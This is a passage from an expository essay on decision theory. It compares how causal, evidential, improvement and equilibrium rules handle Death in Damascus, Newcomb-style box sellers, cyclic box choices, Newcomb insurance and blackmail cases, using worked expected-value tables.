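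Khan thinks it most plausible that u and w move equally and meet at their average. Their sum then never changes, so it determines what the agent does. If Death is 99% reliable, u is 0.01 and w is 0.99, so the sum is 1 and the agent ends up staying. With the lopsided figures of 0.1 and 0.6, the sum is 0.7 and the agent ends up fleeing. By contrast, a causalist who deliberates to equilibrium remains undecided. Khan concludes that Eells's approach can make the two theories agree in Newcomb's problem, but that in Death in Damascus it does so only on assumptions that seem forced.

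Khan's calculation is partly reassuring for stable rules. Staying leads fleeing by 10(u + w) − 9 on the evidential rule and by twice that on the improvement rule. When u and w move equally, neither ranking changes, even though P changes throughout the deliberation. But if w fell to 0.01 while u stayed the same, u + w would drop from 1 to 0.02, and both rules would switch from staying to fleeing. Khan finds it hard to justify changing only one of the figures, because both reflect how well Death predicts.

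In Newcomb's problem, the evidential ranking reverses if deliberation removes the correlation, as it did for the smoker, but the improvement rule ranks taking the money first either way.

### Does the agent know P any better?

A rule that depends only on V and P is little help to an agent who doesn't know P. The probabilities in P are her own, so she may be wrong about them, just as she may be wrong about her act probabilities. But she can have better evidence for P than for her act probabilities. The traveller might learn from Death's record that 60% of the people who went to Aleppo met Death there, as did 90% of those who went to Damascus, but no such record exists of the traveller's present leanings.

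To apply the rule without forecasting her own choice, the agent needs a record that gives the probability of each prediction given each choice. Levi notes that descriptions of Newcomb's problem often give the probability of each choice given each prediction instead. To convert one into the other, she needs unconditional probabilities for the predictions, and these, combined with the record, imply probabilities for her own acts. Suppose the traveller knows only that 30 in 35 of the people Death awaited in Aleppo went to Aleppo, as did 20 in 65 of those Death awaited in Damascus. If he thinks he is equally likely to go to either city, the probability that Death awaits him there is 60% if he goes to Aleppo and 90% if he goes to Damascus. If he is 70% confident of going to Aleppo, these figures become 87% and 66%. With only this record, he needs a forecast of his own choice to apply a rule that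 was meant to work without one.

Levi concludes that problems described in this way are not proper decision problems. His objection doesn't apply to Gallow's examples, which state P directly.

Rabinowicz shows that the probabilities of each state given each act, together with those of each act given each state, determine the probabilities of the acts, leaving no room for a separate forecast of what one will choose. In Murder Lesion, for example, only one probability of shooting, 24%, fits both Joyce's figures for how often people with and without the lesion shoot and the probability of the lesion given each act. Mary can't treat all these figures as fixed and also change her mind about how likely she is to shoot.

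When the agent knows P only roughly, a stable rule may still give a clear answer. On the evidential and improvement rules, the traveller should go to Aleppo as long as Death is less likely to foresee a trip there than a trip to Damascus. If he estimates these chances at 60% and 90%, both estimates could be some way off without changing the answer. If he uses causal decision theory and works out where Death is from his act probabilities, he needs P as well as those probabilities. Raising the 60% to 70%, for example, lowers the threshold for a from 80% to about 67%.

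But a causalist can sometimes do without both P and a forecast. Suppose the traveller learns that Death's book names Damascus for 70% of people like him, but he doesn't know how often its entries are right. If he takes the 70% as his own probability, causal decision theory ranks Aleppo first, by 7 to 3. The evidential and improvement rules can't rank the cities until he knows how accurately Death predicts trips to each one, and they could favour either city depending on those figures.

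## Do changing recommendations cost the agent money?

Several writers argue that anyone who can predict a follower of causal decision theory can take her money. Causalists can blame the predictor for their poverty in Newcomb's problem, but that defence is weaker when the agent could walk away without losing anything and pays anyway.

### The box seller

Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, describe a seller who offers two boxes at $1 each. A customer may buy one or neither. Yesterday the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted he would not buy. Her predictions are right 75% of the time, and he can't make his choice unpredictable to her by randomizing.

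Whichever box he buys has a 25% chance of containing the money. He pays $1 for a box with an expected value of 0.25 × $3 = $0.75, so he loses 25 cents on average.

Causal decision theory still recommends buying. Let p₁ and p₂ be his present probabilities that the seller predicted box 1 and box 2. Box 1 is empty only if she predicted he would buy it, so its expected value is $3(1 − p₁), and that of box 2 is $3(1 − p₂). Since p₁ and p₂ can't add up to more than 1, these values total at least $3, so at least one box is worth $1.50 or more. Buying that box has an expected profit of at least 50 cents, so refusing never ranks first, just as the safe envelope never does.

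A stable rule may not protect him either. If the seller's mistakes divide evenly between the two wrong predictions, the expected profits in dollars are:

| Expected profit | Given that he buys box 1 | Given that he buys box 2 | Given that he buys neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy box 1 | −0.25 | 1.625 | 1.625 |
| Buy box 2 | 1.625 | −0.25 | 1.625 |
| Buy neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Refusing never has the highest expected value, whatever probabilities the agent assigns to its own acts, so no equilibrium gives it a positive probability. In the only equilibrium, taking each box has a probability of one half and an expected profit of about 69 cents. The equilibrium rule therefore permits taking either box and forbids refusing.

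The improvement rule also favours buying. When it compares box 1 with refusing, it scores box 1 at −0.25 and refusing at −1.625, because a customer who refuses has probably passed up two full boxes. Evidential decision theory favours refusing, because it scores box 1 at −0.25 and refusing at 0.

A causalist might want to give the customer a coin whose outcome the seller can't foresee. If the customer let the coin choose his box, he would make at least 50 cents on average. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that causal decision theory never strictly prefers tossing the coin to buying the better-looking box. The seller could also empty both boxes if she saw the customer toss the coin, and he would then go back to choosing for himself.

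They are more hopeful about imprecise probabilities. A customer who judges each option by its lowest expected value will decline both boxes if, for each one, he can't rule out being nearly certain to buy it, because the lowest expected value of each is then about −25 cents. He would still take the thousand in Newcomb's problem. But with the figures above, he declines the boxes only if his range of probabilities for buying each one extends above about 87%.

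A second version makes the loss certain. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday, she offers to cancel the sale for 20 cents, without trying to predict his answer. The customer can't bind himself to refuse the boxes on Tuesday. If he knows he will follow causal decision theory on Tuesday, he expects to buy a box and lose 25 cents, so he pays the 20 cents. He would have lost nothing by refusing both the cancellation and the boxes. Someone who expects to follow the equilibrium rule on Tuesday has the same reason to pay.

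Causalists can say that an agent's perspective may change between decisions. Before the predictor in Newcomb's problem examines an agent, causal decision theory recommends that she pay to commit herself to refusing the thousand, but afterwards it recommends taking it. Oesterheld and Conitzer accept that example, because the agent has lost her influence over the prediction by then, but they point out that she loses no such influence between Monday and Tuesday. They also consider a revised theory under which the agent acts on Tuesday according to the policy she would have chosen on Monday. She saves the 20 cents, but she still buys a box if the seller makes only the single offer.

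### The refused coin

By the same arithmetic, an agent who follows causal decision theory never pays for the unpredictable coin in Ahmed's version of Death in Damascus. As Lu shows in *On Dicing with Death*, if survival is worth 10 and death 0, the values of the two cities add up to 10, so one city is always worth at least 5. The coin is worth only 5 minus the fee.

Deliberating to equilibrium doesn't help. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, value survival at $1,000,000 and the journey to Aleppo at −$1,000, and they assume that Death foresees even how an undecided agent will end up choosing. At equilibrium she is 50.05% confident of staying in Damascus, and the causal formula values either city at $499,500. (They give $500,500, which leaves out the cost of the journey.) A $1 coin that Death can't foresee is worth

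0.5 × 1,000,000 − 0.5 × 1,000 − 1 = 499,499

So she turns it down, although she is certain to die without it and has a 50% chance of living with it. Yudkowsky and Soares call this "wildly irrational".

The same mismatch can cost her money directly. The forum page *Death in Damascus* adds a $1 ticket that pays $11 if she survives. She must buy or decline it while choosing her city. One city always seems to offer at least an even chance of survival, so the ticket seems worth at least $5.50, and she buys it. Once she has chosen, she expects to die and will sell it back for a cent.

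Schwarz, in *Dicing with death*, answers that the case for the coin depends on what exactly Death can foresee. He compares a causalist who remains undecided with someone who follows evidential decision theory:

| What Death can foresee | Causal average | Evidential average |
|---|---|---|
| Neither the coin nor how indecision ends | 5 | 5 minus the fee |
| Only the coin | 5 | 0 |
| Only how indecision ends | 0 | 5 minus the fee |
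| Both | 0 | 0 |

Only the third row favours Ahmed. Even there, Schwarz denies that causal decision theory recommends indecision, since indecision means certain death. But the theory doesn't recommend tossing the coin either. A traveller who is certain that he will toss it can save the fee by going straight to a city, which he thinks gives him the same chance of living. So he can't settle on any choice.

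Schwarz finds this less absurd when the fee is higher. If tossing the coin meant losing his arms, a traveller who was sure he would toss it would have an excellent reason to go straight to Aleppo instead. The improvement rule partly supports this view. It scores the coin at minus the fee and each city at the fee minus 5, so it recommends paying for the coin only when the fee is below 2.5. Evidential decision theory recommends paying anything up to 5. But the argument from a high fee doesn't explain why a traveller should refuse the coin when it costs almost nothing.

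Lu doubts that Death's powers are easy to reconcile with a coin that defeats them. Lu also finds it unclear whether the intuition in favour of the coin would remain once someone explained how Death makes his predictions.

### Paying to switch boxes

Not all of the losses come from changing advice. Gallow, in *Escaping the Cycle*, describes three boxes whose contents depend on a prediction that is right 80% of the time, with a 10% chance of each mistake:

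| V, in dollars | He predicted A | He predicted B | He predicted C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take A | 0 | −100 | 100 |
| Take B | 100 | 0 | −100 |
| Take C | −100 | 100 | 0 |

If the agent can take only A or B, B has an expected value $70 higher whichever one she takes. In the same way, C is better than B, and A is better than C. These preferences form a cycle, but none of them depends on her forecast. Causal decision theory, the improvement rule and the equilibrium rule agree about each pair.

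The circle seems to violate two principles of consistency. One is that adding an irrelevant option can't make an impermissible choice permissible. A diner who prefers steak to chicken shouldn't switch to chicken after learning that fish is also available. But any box that is permissible when all three are available is impermissible when the only alternative is the box that beats it.

The other principle concerns choices in stages. If an agent may pass over a box when choosing among all three, she may also pass it over at the first stage and choose between the other two later, as long as she will stay rational, keep the same desires and learn nothing unexpected. Suppose she must take A now or choose between B and C later. She knows she would later take C, and A is better than C, so she must take A now. By the same reasoning, if she must take B now or choose between A and C later, she must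 take B now. But when all three are available, she can't be required to take both A and B, so she may pass over at least one of them, and the principle fails for that box.

An assistant can exploit these preferences. After the agent picks A, he removes C and offers to swap A for B for a $60 fee. She values B $70 more than A, so she pays. He makes a similar offer if she starts with B or C, and she accepts even if she knew it was coming. The boxes return nothing on average, so she loses $60 a round. She could have had her final box for free by choosing it first and turning down the offer. An agent who follows evidential decision theory values every box at zero and never pays to switch.

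Gallow tries to save the principles by narrowing when a small decision counts as part of a larger one. The values and conditional probabilities must match, and the extra options must also not create a cycle of pairwise preferences with the original ones. When C is available, the agent has a new reason to prefer A to B, because A is better than C and C is better than B. C is therefore relevant to the choice between A and B, so the principles don't apply.

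This gives stable rules an advantage even where no circle arises. Suppose a predictor who is right 80% of the time has put $50 in box F if he predicted the agent would take F, or $60 in box G if he predicted G. An agent who starts out evenly divided between the two boxes values F at $25 and G at $30. Now suppose we add a duplicate of F, which the predictor fills exactly as he fills F. If she starts out evenly divided among the three boxes, she is two-thirds confident of taking one of the F boxes, so she values each of them at $30 and G at $24. The duplicate reverses causal decision theory's ranking without creating a circle. Gallow's own method ranks G first in both cases.

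Gallow's new condition looks designed to exempt the cases where the principles fail, and it doesn't recover the $60. He accepts the loss and calls it an "intrapersonal tragedy of the commons". He treats an agent who can't bind her later self as a series of separate selves, as Buchak does when she defends Rhoda.

### Newcomb insurance

Ahmed uses another choice in two stages to attack the causalist's argument for taking the thousand dollars, which is that anyone who refuses it knows she could have done better. In the first stage, an agent takes either one opaque box or that box and an empty transparent one. The opaque box contains $100 if a predictor expected her to take one box and nothing otherwise. Before opening it, she must bet on the prediction. Betting that it was right wins $25 or loses $75, and betting that it was wrong wins $75 or loses $25. The total payoffs are:

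| Total, in dollars | He predicted one box | He predicted two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take one, bet "right" | 125 | −75 |
| Take one, bet "wrong" | 75 | 75 |
| Take two, bet "right" | 25 | 25 |
| Take two, bet "wrong" | 175 | −25 |

If the predictor is right more than 75% of the time, she should bet "right" at the second stage. But the first plan is $50 worse than the fourth in both states, and the third is $50 worse than the second. So someone who follows causal decision theory at each stage also knows that she could have done better. Ahmed concludes that causalists can't use this complaint against people who refuse the thousand.

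In *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory*, Schwarz answers that the complaint makes sense only for acts the agent controls now. When she chooses her boxes, she can't also choose her later bet, so the fourth plan isn't open to her.

The dominated plan doesn't lose money on average either. With a predictor who is right 80% of the time, taking one box and betting "right" averages 0.8 × 125 − 0.2 × 75 = $85, more than any other plan. The agent's starting forecast matters more. If she knows that she will bet "right", causal decision theory recommends one box if she thinks she is more than 50% likely to take one box, and two boxes if she thinks she is less than 50% likely to. In the second case she gets $25. This is a clear example of a changeable ranking costing money, but two of the stable rules don't prevent it, because the improvement rule scores both acts at 60 and the equilibrium rule permits both.

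Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, doubts that the case could occur by ordinary means. If the agent tries to choose a whole plan in advance, she has only two undominated plans, both of which bet "wrong". As she leans towards taking two boxes, she comes to think that the predictor expected this, so taking one looks better. Leaning towards one box then makes taking two look better. Neal imagines her pressing a button to switch between one box and two until a hidden timer runs out, which makes her final choice effectively random. If the predictor can't foresee it, he is right only half the time, so betting "right" loses $25 on average and the conflict between the stages disappears.

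Neal allows that a predictor could succeed by simulating the agent's thoughts in detail. But then she couldn't tell whether she was the real agent or the simulation, and her choice might determine what went into the box. Neal calculates that under this assumption causal decision theory recommends taking one box and betting "right", as evidential decision theory does.

This argument depends on people who try to choose a whole plan. An agent who looks ahead and sees that she will bet "right" doesn't waver, because expecting to make either choice of boxes supports making it, and a predictor might well foresee her choice. Neal replies that many participants would use the unstable method, and that we can't ignore them because the example is meant to test such methods.

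Neal also wonders whether the argument covers the box seller, whose customer does waver between the boxes. But the seller doesn't need to be very accurate. If she is right 55% of the time, she can put $2.10 in a box instead of $3. One box then always seems to the customer to be worth at least $1.05, but the one he buys is worth 0.45 × $2.10 on average, or about 95 cents. People often seem to fail when they try to be unpredictable. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online program that had reportedly played about 2.2 million rounds of rock, paper, scissors against people and won 61% more often than it lost.

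### Does losing money show irrationality?

*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) proves that a common kind of learning program can't always learn to choose differently when it keeps losing money. The program estimates the reward from each action and comes to favour the actions with the highest estimates, while the rewards depend partly on how likely it is to take each action. If its estimates become accurate, it can settle only on what the paper calls a ratifiable policy, which is an equilibrium in the sense used for human deliberators. In the paper's version of Newcomb's problem, the only such policy is to take both boxes, for a reward of 5, although always taking one would earn 10. A ratifiable policy always exists if the rewards vary continuously with the policy, but the program may never settle on one. In Death in Damascus, for example,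 a program that nearly always takes its current favourite action keeps switching cities.

Losing money is weak evidence against a rule if any rule would lose in some situation. Yudkowsky and Soares grant that someone could always reward or punish people for using a particular decision procedure. Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, argues that evidentialists' winnings in Newcomb's problem don't vindicate their theory, because their success doesn't generalize. Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore look for voluntary losses, which the agent could have avoided by walking away.

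Evidential decision theory leads to voluntary losses too. In an example that Yudkowsky and Soares discuss, a homeowner has heard a rumour that termites have done $1,000,000 of damage to her house. An honest blackmailer knows whether the rumour is true and can predict whether she will pay him $1,000. He sends a letter asking for the money only if the house is sound and she will pay, or if it has termites and she won't. Given the letter, paying is proof that the house is sound, so evidential decision theory recommends paying. But paying does not affect the house, and because she would pay, she receives the letter only when there is no damage. The other rules recommend refusing, because refusing saves $1,000 either way.

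The following table shows which rules lead to each avoidable loss:

| Avoidable loss | Causal | Evidential | Improvement | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buying the seller's box | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Refusing a cheap coin | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Paying $60 to switch boxes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Paying the blackmailer | No | Yes | No | No |

The equilibrium rule is stable, unlike causal decision theory, but both lose in the same three cases. The losses are therefore a poor argument for stability itself.

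They may still be an argument against particular rules. When a loss requires two decisions, a causalist can say that the agent doesn't control her later choice. That reply doesn't apply to a customer who buys a single box, so a causalist has to say instead that the customer made a good bet, since he expected a profit on his earlier probabilities. The expected loss of 25 cents uses the probabilities he has once he knows which box he is buying. If 1,000 such customers each buy a box, about 250 of them gain $2 and 750 lose $1, so the seller makes about $250. Each of the 750 can truthfully say that the other box contained $3, but each also knew before paying that whichever box he chose would probably be empty.

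A follower of the improvement rule can't appeal to her earlier probabilities, because under that rule she must judge the purchase by the beliefs she has if she makes it. She buys the box expecting to lose 25 cents on it. She has to argue that refusing would have been a bigger mistake, because she would then have left behind two boxes that were probably full.
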